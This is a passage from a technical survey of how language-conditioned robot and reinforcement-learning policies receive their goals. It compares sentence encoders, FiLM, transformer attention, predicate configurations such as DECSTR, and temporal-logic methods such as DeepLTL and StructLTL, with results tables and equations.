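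Perez and colleagues found much smaller differences when they used FiLM to answer questions about CLEVR pictures. Full FiLM was right 97.4% of the time. Fixing the scale at 1, which leaves only the shift, reduced this to 95.9%, and so did limiting the scale to between 0 and 1 as gated attention does. Two differences between the studies may explain why appending did so badly in Doom. Perez and colleagues applied the shift in several successive blocks, with more image processing after each, whereas Chaplot and colleagues appended the sentence once, after all the image processing. Perez and colleagues also trained their network on labelled answers, which provide much more information than the occasional rewards used in Doom.

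Silva and colleagues also found that success depended heavily on how the network received the goal vector. When they appended the vector to the robot's state in a standard network, the success rate on the training tasks was 0% with their language encoder and 8% with a one-hot code. When the vector instead controlled how strongly different parts of the network fed into one another, the rate was 38.1% with the language encoder and 36.3% with the one-hot code.

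### Comparing the encoders

Chan and colleagues tested all three encoders in the Doom environment, feeding each into the same kind of gated attention. The one-hot encoder used a separate trainable vector for each instruction. They trained the GRU together with the policy. They kept the pretrained encoder, InferLite, frozen and added a trainable linear layer to reduce its output from 4,096 dimensions to the 256 that the others used. All three agents also learned from failed attempts through hindsight advice, which relabels each attempt with a sentence describing what the agent reached.

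Some instructions named one target among seven objects. Others named two, as in "Go to the red torch and Go to the pillar", with five objects in view from the start.

| Encoder | Single target | Combined targets | Unseen combined instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | 0.80 | 0.24 | – |
| GRU, trained with the policy | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| InferLite, frozen | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

The one-hot code fell behind when the number of instructions grew. Fifty instructions make 1,225 pairs, and with a one-hot code the agent has to learn each pair separately, even if it can already follow both instructions in the pair. Xie and colleagues' ID numbers and Jiang and colleagues' interchangeable slots failed in the same way.

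One likely reason the GRU beat InferLite on words that both had seen in training is that the whole GRU was trained on the reward. It could use all of its 256 numbers for the colours, sizes and object types that matter in this game. InferLite was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which doesn't require its output to link "red" to "torch" in a form that is easy to read off. The linear layer could reweight InferLite's numbers but could not compute new ones from the words. Chan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could do so by fine-tuning InferLite or by putting a larger trainable network after it.

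The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because each figure is an average over only two training runs. With so few runs, an ordinary t-test can't separate 0.97 from 0.88, or even 0.83 from 0.62, though the one-hot code's 0.24 is convincingly lower. Hill and colleagues' frozen BERT did just as well on training instructions as encoders learned from scratch, so frozen encoders don't always do worse on known words.

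To test how the InferLite agent trained on single targets handled unknown words, Chan and colleagues replaced one word in each instruction with a synonym. "Torch" became "lamp" or "lantern", "red" became "crimson", and "skull" became "cranium". The agent still succeeded 66% of the time on the training instructions and 62% on the held-out ones. A GRU with its own vocabulary has no trained vector for "crimson", so it would get no colour information from that word.

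Silva and colleagues combined the two approaches by starting from pretrained word vectors and training an LSTM, a close relative of the GRU, to read them. They averaged results over five runs. Under reinforcement learning, success on the ten training tasks was nearly the same for this encoder (38.1%), a one-hot code (36.3%) and BERT (35.2%). The differences were larger on tasks the agents had never practised. When told to push a ball into a goal, agents using the combined encoder succeeded 34% of the time, those using BERT 16%, and those using the one-hot code never. Agents using the same LSTM with random starting word vectors also never succeeded, and the word "ball" had not appeared in their training. At pushing a handle, however, the combined encoder led to only 1% success, while an average of the same pretrained word vectors led to 36%.

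### One vector for each word

A single goal vector has to hold the whole sentence. Transformer policies can instead keep a separate vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) and look up the tokens they need. For each part $i$ of the image, the network computes a query $q_i$. For each token $j$, it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The image part then receives a weighted average of the values:

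$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt d)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys. Suppose the part of the image that shows the red block has a score of 3 with "red" and 0 with each of the other seven words. The weight on "red" is then $e^3/(e^3+7)$, or about 0.74, so roughly three quarters of what this part receives comes from one word. The part that shows the green block can draw on "green" at the same moment. With gated attention, by contrast, every position in the image gets the same set of weights.

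Hill and colleagues tried a version of this by treating each visual channel as an extra word and letting words and channels attend to one another. By itself, this was no better than averaging BERT's vectors, and worse when both nouns were synonyms (47% success against 57%). They suspected that the added layer had overfitted to the templates. When they put random typing errors into the training instructions, success with two synonyms rose to 70%, even though the test instructions contained no errors.

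Li, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, used a language model as the whole policy. They wrote the goal, the visible objects and the past actions as one sequence, fed it to GPT-2 and trained the network to predict an expert's next action in a simulated household. They then tested it on tasks that combined familiar objects in new ways. For example, training goals involved plates and fridges, but never putting a plate in a fridge.

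| Version of the policy | Familiar kinds of task | Novel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| Same network without pretraining | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-2, frozen | 51.2% | 17.0% |
| Inputs averaged into single vectors | 74.0% | 2.0% |

Averaging nearly eliminated success on novel tasks. Li and colleagues also averaged the observations and past actions, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the goal vector.

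Pretraining helped on the novel tasks, apparently because the policy inherited a general ability to process sequences from GPT-2 rather than knowledge of what words mean. Li and colleagues shuffled the whole vocabulary, so that the goal of putting a fork on a table became a string of unrelated words, and the fine-tuned policy still reached 58.8% after 20,000 demonstrations. Shuffling should do more harm to an agent that has to understand synonyms it never saw in training, because it destroys the similarities between words that such an agent relies on.

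The poor result for frozen GPT-2 is consistent with Hill and colleagues' reasons for freezing BERT, which only had to encode the sentence while a separate network learned to process observations and choose actions. GPT-2 also had to do those two tasks itself, and its training on text had not prepared it for them.

### Learning the vector from pictures of the result

A sentence encoder can also get its training signal from images. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) used 7,000 recordings of a real robot arm that were labelled with instructions and 47,000 that were not. The unlabelled recordings can still train a policy if the goal is a picture, because the last frame of any recording shows something the robot achieved. For the same policy to follow instructions, the encoder has to turn a sentence into nearly the same goal vector as the corresponding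 picture.

They therefore trained two encoders together, one for sentences and one for pairs of images showing the scene before and after. Let $C^+$ be the cosine similarity between a sentence and the image pair it belongs to, and $C^-_i$ its similarity to other image pairs. The loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(C^+/\tau)}{\exp(C^+/\tau) + \sum_i \exp(C^-_i/\tau)},$$

plus a matching term that compares one image pair with many sentences. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates close matches from poor ones. The loss falls as the sentence moves towards its own image pair and away from the others. No reward is involved.

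The "before" image is essential because "put the red block on the green block" describes only what changed, while a photograph of the finished stack also shows the blue block, the table and the lighting. When Myers and colleagues compared sentences with the final image alone, the robot failed almost completely. The wrong answers also need to include image pairs from the same scene. If every other pair came from a different kitchen, the encoder could find the right one just by checking which objects are present. Myers and colleagues therefore filled half of each batch with recordings in their stored order, which put many from the same scene side by side. With the three blocks, the encoder would then have to learn which block ended up on top.

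Their policy, which receives the goal vector through FiLM, beat every alternative by a significant margin on 8 of 15 new instructions. A policy trained only on the labelled recordings failed at all 15. Freezing the encoders during policy training worked about as well as training everything together, perhaps because the encoders had already learned most of what the policy needed from the image comparison.

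### Current robot models

Most recent vision-language-action models pass the instruction to a vision-language model, a transformer pretrained on images and text. Many add a smaller network, the action expert, that produces the movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* describes two designs. In π0.5, the expert attends to the image and instruction tokens inside the same stack of layers. In GR00T N1.7, the expert is a separate network that attends to the vision-language model's output. In both designs, the expert gets information about the instruction only from the vision-language model, so it inherits any error in that model's encoding of the instruction.

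The experts usually learn by flow matching. During training, the expert receives a mixture of the correct action $a$ and random noise $\epsilon$, namely $a_t = t a + (1-t)\epsilon$, and has to predict the direction from the noise to the action. If $H$ stands for the vectors it receives from the vision-language model and $v$ for its prediction, the loss is

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v(a_t, t; H) - (a - \epsilon) \big\rVert^2.$$

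Designers disagree about whether the gradient of this loss should continue through $H$ into the pretrained model. They can block it by replacing $H$ with $\mathrm{sg}(H)$, which has the same value but a derivative of zero. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) argues for blocking it, because a new expert starts with random parameters and can disrupt the pretrained model's training. It adds that blocking makes sense only if the vision-language model also learns to predict actions as part of its text output, since otherwise nothing teaches it which details matter for movement. *LabVLA* (2026), which presents a model for laboratory robots, reports that letting the gradient through made the model worse at following instructions and at locating rare instruments.

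Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the two choices separately in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, keeping the architecture fixed. When both parts trained together from the start, letting the gradient through increased route progress in simulated driving by about 17% if the vision-language model also learned to predict actions, and by about 40% if it did not. Robot manipulation also improved in both cases. These results measure driving and task progress, but the concern in *LabVLA* was about language, and a model could move more accurately while becoming worse at telling two rare instruments apart.

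### Choosing an encoder and spotting a bad one

A one-hot code is enough for six fixed sentences. When templates generate hundreds of combinations, a recurrent encoder trained with the policy is a sensible default, as long as every word users may type also appears in training. If users choose their own words, the encoder needs pretrained vectors. Freezing them is safer when the policy learns from a narrow set of templates. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the training data are varied, or when a second loss, such as Myers and colleagues' image comparison, preserves what the encoder learned about language in pretraining.

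A one-hot code is also useful as a control. If a policy learns a few instructions from one-hot codes but not from sentences, the language encoder is probably at fault. In Silva and colleagues' imitation-learning experiments, the agent scored 41.9% on the training tasks with BERT's vectors and 58.9% with one-hot codes, so BERT's vectors were limiting its performance. If both versions fail, the problem is more likely outside the encoder, for instance in how the vector enters the policy.

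Some tests of a sentence encoder don't need a robot, such as computing the cosine similarity between the vectors for "put the red block on the green block" and the reverse instruction. If the similarity is almost exactly 1, the policy will struggle to tell the two instructions apart. Chan and colleagues compared every pair of instructions this way and found that the GRU and InferLite grouped instructions by object, colour and size, while the one-hot code's learned vectors were almost unrelated to each other. Myers and colleagues gave their encoder a new sentence and 256 image pairs and checked whether the right pair was among the five closest to the sentence. With only 3,000 labelled recordings, the right pair was in the top five 73% of the time.

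Li and colleagues separate grounding errors, such as putting cutlets in the fridge instead of salmon, from policy errors, such as never finding the salmon. Only grounding errors point to a problem with the encoder. Another warning sign is an agent that does the same thing whatever the instruction is. Silva and colleagues' one-hot agents, for example, treated every unfamiliar task as a request to press a button.

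A policy may fail to act on a long instruction even when the encoder is good. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied two current robot policies after they had stalled partway through a multi-step task. Rewording the whole instruction made almost no difference. Replacing it with the correct next step, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove", made the policies 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, from about 3% to about 13%. The policies could sometimes carry out the step when an instruction named it, but often failed to infer from the full instruction that it came next.

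## Using a fixed list of predicates as the goal

A designer can also leave out the language encoder and describe the goal as a list of statements that should be true. Each statement is a semantic predicate, such as close(red, green). The designer picks the predicates once, and a program tests all of them at every step. The resulting list of ones and zeros is the state's semantic configuration.

A goal is a list of predicate values that the agent should bring about. The policy receives this list as its goal vector, and the goal-achievement function compares it with the current configuration. The goal vector and the function rely on the same predicate definitions, so they can't conflict the way a sentence encoder and a separately built reward can.

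### Nine facts about three blocks

DECSTR, the agent that Akakzia and colleagues built for the three-block table, uses only two relations. "Close" works the same in both directions, so three blocks give three "close" predicates. "Above" does not, so there are six of those. Nine yes-or-no facts make 2⁹ = 512 possible lists, but most of them are physically impossible, such as any list with red above green and green above red. The arm can reach 35:

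| Arrangement | Configurations |
|---|---|
| No block on top of another | 8 |
| Two blocks stacked, the third on the table | 18 |
| One block resting on the other two | 3 |
| Tower of three | 6 |

The goal "red on green, blue far away" has ones in two slots. The configuration below it describes a state in which the red block is on the green one, but the blue block lies beside them and is close only to the green block.

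| | close (r,g) | close (r,b) | close (g,b) | above (r,g) | above (g,r) | above (r,b) | above (b,r) | above (g,b) | above (b,g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If $c(s)$ is the configuration of state $s$, the reward is

$$R(s, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c(s) = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

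The state differs from the goal in the third slot, so the agent gets no reward, even though anyone who had asked it to "put the red block on the green block" would be satisfied. Six of the 35 configurations have the red block resting on the green one. The blue block can be far away, close to the green block, close to both, on top of the red block, underneath the green block, or next to the green block with red resting on both. A DECSTR goal matches exactly one of these, because the goal vector has to specify where the blue block goes even though the sentence doesn't mention it. To follow sentences, DECSTR therefore needs another module that generates complete configurations to fit them. Akakzia and colleagues suggest that later versions could target only some of the predicates.

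The written definition of "above" compares only the heights of two blocks. By that definition, a red block on a green one would also be above a blue block at the far end of the table, and the sixth slot would be 1. But in one configuration that Akakzia and colleagues illustrate, the blue block is on the red one with the green block nearby, and "blue above green" is 0. The test used in practice must therefore also check that one block is over the other.

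### Choosing what to practise

DECSTR isn't given advance information about which of the 512 lists are possible. It picks its first goal at random, then chooses only among configurations in which an earlier attempt ended. It sorts these into five equal buckets by order of discovery. This assumes that it reaches easy configurations first.

About one attempt in ten is a self-test on a known goal picked at random. For each bucket $i$, the agent computes its competence $C_i$, the success rate over the more recent half of the last 1,800 self-tests, and its learning progress $LP_i$, which is $C_i$ minus the success rate over the earlier half. The bucket's score is its recent failure rate times the size of its learning progress, whether up or down:

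$$w_i = |LP_i|\,(1 - C_i).$$

The agent then picks its next practice goal from bucket $i$ with probability $w_i / \sum_j w_j$, that bucket's share of the total score.

Suppose the success rate has risen from 30% to 50% in one bucket, fallen from 80% to 60% in another, and risen from 97% to 98% in a third, while the last two are still at zero. The improving bucket scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, the declining one 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the nearly mastered one 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. The agent spends about 55% of its practice on the improving bucket and 44% on the declining one, which it seems to be forgetting. The two buckets at zero get no practice until a self-test happens to succeed.

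The policy network also uses the structure of the predicates. A small shared network processes each of the six ordered pairs of blocks separately, along with the gripper, the current configuration and the goal. The policy adds up the six outputs, and a final network turns the sum into a motor command. Because the same parameters handle every pair, practice at putting red on green also helps the policy put blue on red.

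The shared network also receives the predicate slots in an order that depends on the pair. For (red, green) it receives the slot for "red above green", and for (green, red) it receives "green above red" in the same input position. It therefore has to learn only one behaviour, putting the first block of the pair on the second.

With these components, DECSTR learned to reach all 35 configurations. Akakzia and colleagues removed one component at a time: the pairwise network, the reversal trick, the choice of goals by learning progress, and the attempts that began with blocks already stacked or in the gripper. Each removal made the agent significantly worse. Replacing the automatic buckets with ones sorted by an expert made no significant difference.

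They also trained a version whose goal vector held nine target coordinates, three for each block, instead of nine predicates. It reached 95% success after about 708,000 attempts, whereas DECSTR needed 1,238,000. Coordinates give a denser signal, and this version also earned partial reward for each block in its place. But DECSTR moved the blocks about 26 cm less per goal and finished 13 steps sooner, because it could use whichever suitable arrangement was nearest. An agent with target coordinates has to move the stack to a particular spot even if a suitable one already stands elsewhere.

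### The same facts as bits or as a sentence

*Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings* (Hamm, 2026) tested whether a list of bits is a better goal vector than a sentence with the same content, using a simulated arm with a drawer, a small block and a large cylinder. One version of the policy received a bit for each predicate, while the other received text listing the predicates that should be true, encoded by CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. Both versions learned from recorded demonstrations without a programmed reward and differed only in the goal vector.

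| How the policy received its goal | Predicate bits | Text through CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| One skill, tested by itself | 74% | 82% |
| Whole task, one skill at a time | 52% | 58% |
| Whole task as a single goal | 35% | 48% |

With whole-task goals, the bits did better than text at closing the drawer (80% against 60%), a goal that depends on a single fact. They did much worse at picking up the block and placing it on the drawer (8% against 38%). Hamm concludes that the text encoding mainly helps when a goal combines several facts. However, the comparison may favour text, because the part of the network that processes states and actions had learned to work with CLIP's image vectors before Hamm froze it. Each policy also had only ten attempts per task, so small differences mean little.

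### Goals with an order

A semantic configuration describes a single moment, so it can't express "put the red block on the green block, then put the blue block on the red block". It also has to set every predicate to true or false. Logical connectives remove both restrictions. A DECSTR goal amounts to nine statements joined by "and", such as close(red, green) and not close(red, blue). An engineer can instead keep only above(red, green) and leave the blue block's position unspecified.

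Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds operators for time. F *p* ("eventually") means that *p* is true now or at some later step. G *p* ("always") means that *p* is true from now on. *p* U *q* ("until") means that *q* becomes true at some point and *p* holds at every step before that. The two-part instruction can then be written as

$$\mathsf{F}\big(\text{above(red, green)} \wedge \mathsf{F}\ \text{above(blue, red)}\big).$$

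Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, turn such a formula into a reward by rewriting it after every step so that it contains only what remains to be done. They call this progression. For "eventually", the rule is

$$\text{prog}(\sigma, \mathsf{F}\,\psi) = \text{prog}(\sigma, \psi) \vee \mathsf{F}\,\psi,$$

where $\sigma$ is the set of predicates that are true at that step. In words, either $\psi$ comes true now or the agent still has to achieve it. A single predicate becomes "true" if it is in $\sigma$ and "false" if it is not. The agent gets 1 when the whole formula has shrunk to "true", −1 when it has shrunk to "false", and 0 otherwise.

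| Event | Formula after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches for the red block | F(above(red, green) ∧ F above(blue, red)) | 0 |
| The red block lands on the green block | F above(blue, red) | 0 |
| The blue block lands on the red block | true | 1 |

This formula can't become false, because there is always time left to satisfy it. The formula ¬close(blue, green) U above(red, green) can, because it requires the arm to keep the blue block away from the green one until the red block is above the green one. If the blue block gets too close before then, the attempt ends with a reward of −1.

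Progression also lets a policy work without remembering earlier states, even when the reward depends on them. For example, a photograph of a blue block on a red one doesn't show whether the red block was ever on the green one. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that a policy given only the current state and the remaining formula can do as well as one that remembers the whole attempt. The goal vector therefore changes as soon as the agent completes part of the task.

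An exact formula can still be the wrong one. After stacking red on green, the arm could take the red block off again, put it on the table, and place the blue block on it there. This satisfies the formula without producing a tower. The obvious repair is to require both relations at the end, F(above(red, green) ∧ above(blue, red)), but then the arm may join blue to red first and lift the pair onto green. To get a tower built in the stated order, the engineer needs something like

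$$\big(\neg\text{above(blue, red)}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{above(red, green)}\big) \wedge \mathsf{F}\big(\text{above(red, green)} \wedge \text{above(blue, red)}\big).$$

### Turning a formula into a goal vector

A formula has the shape of a tree. In the two-part instruction, the outer F is at the top, "and" is below it, and the predicates are at the tips. Vaezipoor and colleagues feed this tree to a graph neural network, which they train together with the policy. Each node in the network repeatedly updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors. Networks that read the formula as a string of symbols, such as a GRU, generalised less well to new formulas. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also favours graphs over strings, arguing that strings capture complex relations less effectively when there are many tasks.

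With this approach, the network has to learn from rewards what "eventually" and "until" mean. It also can't learn tasks that never finish. For example, "Put the red block on the green block and leave it there" is written FG above(red, green), which progression never reduces to "true", no matter how long the red block stays there. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) explains that rewarding such tasks requires information that progression doesn't keep.

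Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, get around both problems by translating the formula into an automaton, a diagram of the stages a task can be in. The two-part instruction has three: waiting for red on green, waiting for blue on red, and done. A standard algorithm builds the diagram, and a search lists the routes through it that satisfy the formula. Each route becomes a reach-avoid sequence,

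$$\sigma = \big((A_1^+, A_1^-),\ (A_2^+, A_2^-),\ \ldots\big),$$

where $A_i^+$ contains the configurations that complete step $i$ and $A_i^-$ those that would knock the task off the route. During training, the agent gets random sequences of this kind. It earns 1 for completing all the steps, −1 for entering a forbidden configuration, and 0 otherwise. When it later receives a formula with several possible routes, it follows the one that its own value estimates rate as most promising. For a task that never finishes, it repeats the final loop a fixed number of times.

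To make a goal vector, the network gives every configuration $a$ a learned vector $\eta(a)$ and combines each set by adding, which makes the order within the set irrelevant:

$$e_A = \rho\Big(\sum_{a \in A} \eta(a)\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is a small trained network. A GRU then reads the steps from last to first, so the agent's current step is the most recent input to its summary.

Jackermeier and Abate tested the agent on 16 complicated formulas in a letter grid and two navigation environments. Its average success rate was 96%, compared with 61% for LTL2Action and 80% for GCRL-LTL, which pursues one subgoal at a time. In the letter grid, the agent had trained on sequences of at most three steps, yet it visited twelve letters in the right order in 98% of attempts. When each of six steps had its own letter to avoid, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 62% for GCRL-LTL and 13% for LTL2Action.

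Planning one subgoal at a time is risky when an early choice affects later ones. Vaezipoor and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but only one contains a green square. An agent that is told to visit blue and then green, but plans only for blue, picks the wrong room half the time. With the blocks, such an agent might place the red block so near the edge of the green one that the blue one then falls off.

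DeepLTL's weakness is that it represents a condition as a set of configurations without marking what they have in common. For example, six of the 35 block configurations have red on green, so the set $A^+$ for that condition has six members. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called StructLTL, which replaces each set with the shortest logical formula that is true of exactly the same configurations. The six configurations become above(red, green). StructLTL finds the formula with an algorithm that engineers use to simplify digital circuits.

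StructLTL stores one learned vector $e$ per predicate and builds up the rest. Each formula consists of one or more clauses joined by "or", and each clause consists of predicates or negated predicates joined by "and". The vector for the formula is

$$z = f_\vee\Big(\sum_i f_\wedge\Big(\sum_j \Pi(e_{ij})\Big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi$ applies a learned transformation to negated predicates and leaves the others alone, and $f_\wedge$ and $f_\vee$ are small networks for clauses and whole formulas. An attention layer then lets the current step take later steps into account, with less weight on distant ones.

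This pays off where many predicates can be true at once. Jackermeier and colleagues built a simulated warehouse in which an agent carries crates and vases between regions. They also trained agents on conditions that joined at most two predicates with "and" and tested them on conditions that joined three. Averaged over the tasks in each group, the success rates were:

| Warehouse tasks | StructLTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL variant | LTL2Action |
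|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with complex combinations | 92% | 60% | 61% | 27% |
| Six with unseen combinations of three | 92% | 41% | 63% | – |

On three of the unseen combinations, DeepLTL succeeded at most 12% of the time, probably because it had no trained vector for configurations it had never had to produce. On one simpler warehouse task, however, StructLTL scored 80%, below DeepLTL at 88% and the GenZ-LTL variant at 93%.

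Learning becomes harder as the number of predicates grows. When Jackermeier and Abate increased the number of coloured regions in one environment from 8 to 20, success rates generally fell and varied more between training runs. If a run never learns to reach one region, every task that includes that region fails. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), the most recent comparison, reimplements six methods in a single code base so that only the methods differ. The methods that could plan over a whole task struggled as the number of predicates grew, while those that scaled better looked only one subgoal ahead and relied on hand-written rules, specific to each environment, to simplify what the agent observes. *PlatoLTL* (2026) gives predicates parameters, so that experience with above(red, green) can carry over to above(red, blue).

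### What the engineer has to supply

A program can generate millions of predicate goals, each with its own reward, just as it can with template sentences. Each goal always means the same set of states. Predicate goals are also readable. If DECSTR fails, an engineer can compare the goal's nine digits with those of the state it reached and see that the blue block was too close. The engineer couldn't do this with a goal vector of 256 unlabelled numbers.

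Akakzia and colleagues also argue that choosing predicates takes less knowledge of the domain than listing goals and writing a reward function for each. This is convincing for the blocks, where two relations cover 35 goals and nobody had to work out in advance which 35 were possible. The saving depends on how many goals share the same predicates, and Hamm needed twelve predicates for five tasks.

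Each predicate also needs a detector, and the reward is only as exact as the detectors. Hamm set the thresholds for three contact predicates, such as whether the gripper is around the drawer handle, by trial and error. The predicates were too noisy to mark where one part of a movement ended and the next began, so he used the moment the object first moved instead. In one task, the arm had to push the cylinder and then open the drawer. The benchmark's own geometric check counted one success in ten attempts, while the predicates counted six. The other five attempts ended because the predicates registered the goal as reached, although the geometric check counted them as failures.

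These problems would be worse outside simulation, where a program can't look up the blocks' positions. StructLTL and its predecessors assume access to the true value of every predicate, which Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If each of DECSTR's nine tests were right 95% of the time, with independent errors, all nine would be right only about 63% of the time (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). Because an exact match requires all nine to be right, more than a third of successes would receive no reward.

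"Eventually" goals have the opposite problem, because a single false alarm permanently completes F above(red, green). If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a 50-step attempt has about a 40% chance of ending in an undeserved reward. A detector that checks only positions could also fire while the gripper is still holding the red block over the green one. Requiring the predicate to hold for several steps in a row would help with both problems.

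The list also limits what anyone can ask for. DECSTR has no predicate for "left of", so a goal can't specify that the red block should be to the left of the green one. A goal also can't require the red block to stay the right way up. This matters because the agent is free to do anything the predicates don't cover, and the Lego-stacking agent described earlier learned to flip its brick.

An engineer can add a missing predicate, but the policy would then need retraining with a longer goal vector. For three blocks, "left of" would need six more slots, raising the number of possible lists from 512 to 32,768. Adding blocks has a similar effect. With $n$ blocks, "close" and "above" alone take $3n(n-1)/2$ slots, which is 9 for three blocks but 135 for ten.

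## Translating free sentences into predicates or target states

Few people will want to give a robot its goal as nine ones and zeros. A designer can let them write sentences by putting a translator in front of the policy. The translator $T$ takes the sentence $l$, and sometimes the starting state $s_0$, and produces a goal $g$ of a kind that the policy can already reach:

$$g \sim T(\,\cdot \mid l, s_0), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid s_t, g).$$

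The policy receives only the translated goal, so "Put the red block on the green block" and "the red one goes on top of the green one" lead to the same behaviour as long as the translator turns both into the same goal. An engineer can therefore train the policy without any language and add new wordings later by retraining only the translator. However, if the translator produces the wrong goal, the policy may pursue it just as competently as the right one.

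### From a sentence to a full configuration

DECSTR learned to reach all 35 arrangements of the three blocks without any language. Akakzia and colleagues then added a translator, which they call a goal generator. To train it, they collected 5,000 triplets of starting configuration, sentence and final configuration by letting the trained agent pursue its goals while a program described one change in the relations between blocks. The program had 102 sentences, made from 17 patterns and the six ordered pairs of blocks. In one possible triplet, the blocks start far apart, the sentence is "put red on_top_of green", and at the end red is on green with blue still far away.

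This is difficult because one sentence fits many final configurations, 16.7 on average for a given start. Suppose in some triplets for this sentence the blue block ends up on the red one, and in others under the green one. An ordinary network trained to predict the final configuration would give both facts a middling probability. Deciding each slot separately could then produce a tower with the blue block at both ends.

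Akakzia and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder, which adds a random vector $z$ to settle such choices together. During training, an encoder network receives the final configuration $c_f$, the starting configuration $c_i$ and the sentence $d$, and outputs a probability distribution over $z$, a list of 27 numbers. A decoder network receives a sample of $z$ along with $c_i$ and $d$, and tries to reconstruct $c_f$. The loss is

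$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(c_f, \hat c_f) + 0.6\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid c_f, c_i, d)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong slots in the reconstruction $\hat c_f$, and the second keeps the encoder's distribution close to a standard normal. After training, the encoder is no longer needed. The agent draws a random $z$ from the standard normal and the decoder turns it into a goal, so different draws can give different goals for the same sentence. Training the generator took about two minutes on one processor.

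Akakzia and colleagues measured precision, the share of generated goals that fit both the sentence and the starting state, and recall, the share of all fitting goals that appeared in 100 draws.

| Test set | What was missing from the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 80% of the fitting final configurations | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 2 | Two pairings of a start with a sentence | 0.93 | 0.94 |
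| 3 | One starting configuration | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Two sentences | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 5 | That start and those sentences together | 0.98 | 0.92 |

*Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (Colas, Akakzia and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same generator, reports the same numbers with the two measures swapped. Either way, none is below 0.90. But sets 2 and 5 each contain only two pairs of starting state and sentence, and the new sentences in set 4 closely resembled training sentences. One was "put green on_top_of red", while "put green above red" stayed in the training data. The generator had already seen every word in training. These results show that it can fill gaps in a small grid of sentences, but not what it would do with "stack the red one".

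### Several goals for one sentence

When the agent fails, it can draw a different goal for the same sentence. Its first goal for "put red on_top_of green" might be a tower with blue at the bottom. If the arm drops a block, the next goal might be just red on green, which takes only one move. Over the 102 sentences, DECSTR succeeded 89% of the time on the first attempt and 99% within five attempts, without anyone resetting the blocks. Some of this gain may come from the extra attempts alone. A comparison with an agent that kept its first goal for all five attempts would have shown how much switching goals adds.

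Given the same sentence 50 times, the agent produced an average of 15.6 different configurations. Akakzia and colleagues consider this diversity an advantage, and it helps after a failure. But it could annoy a user who writes "put red close_to green" and gets a pyramid. One remedy would be to sample many goals and pick the one that changes the fewest predicates.

Sets of goals also make it possible to combine sentences. "And" becomes the intersection of two sets, "or" their union, and "not" the complement within the configurations the agent has discovered. For example, only one of the six configurations with red on green also has blue on red, so the intersection of "put red on_top_of green" and "put blue on_top_of red" is a single tower. On 500 random combinations, the agent succeeded 74% of the time on the first attempt and 94% within five attempts.

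"Not" is the riskiest of the three operations. If the generator misses a goal that fits "put red on_top_of green", the complement will include that goal, and the agent may build it when told not to. With "and", a missed goal only leaves the agent with fewer goals to choose from, unless it was the only one left.

For comparison, Akakzia and colleagues trained a policy directly on the 102 sentences. It succeeded 76% of the time, however many attempts it had. It could always move blocks together or apart but never stacked them, and the 24 sentences that ask for a stack account for its failures. Akakzia and colleagues report 14,000 training attempts for this policy, while DECSTR needed more than a million to reach 95%. Unless the 14,000 figure is a misprint, the policy may have failed to stack because its training was short rather than because it lacked a translator.

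Sentences were much harder to translate into target coordinates than into predicates, even though the policy had learned more easily from coordinates. When Akakzia and colleagues trained a generator for the version of DECSTR that used target coordinates, its recall was at most 0.06 on any test set, and both precision and recall were zero on the unfamiliar sentences. Countless coordinates satisfy "red on green", and 5,000 examples cover very few of them.

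### Learning the predicates from descriptions

DECSTR's generator needs someone to choose the predicates. *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents TALAR, a method that learns its own. Pang and colleagues tested it in the simulated environment with five coloured balls that Jiang and colleagues had used for their question goals. Here, each goal is to move one ball to the front, back, left or right of another, which makes 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 goals. Each has 18 wordings, nine for training and nine for testing. The training data were 100,000 changes of state, each with a description. Pang and colleagues collected them with a policy that could already move any ball to a chosen position, so the method started with a working policy.

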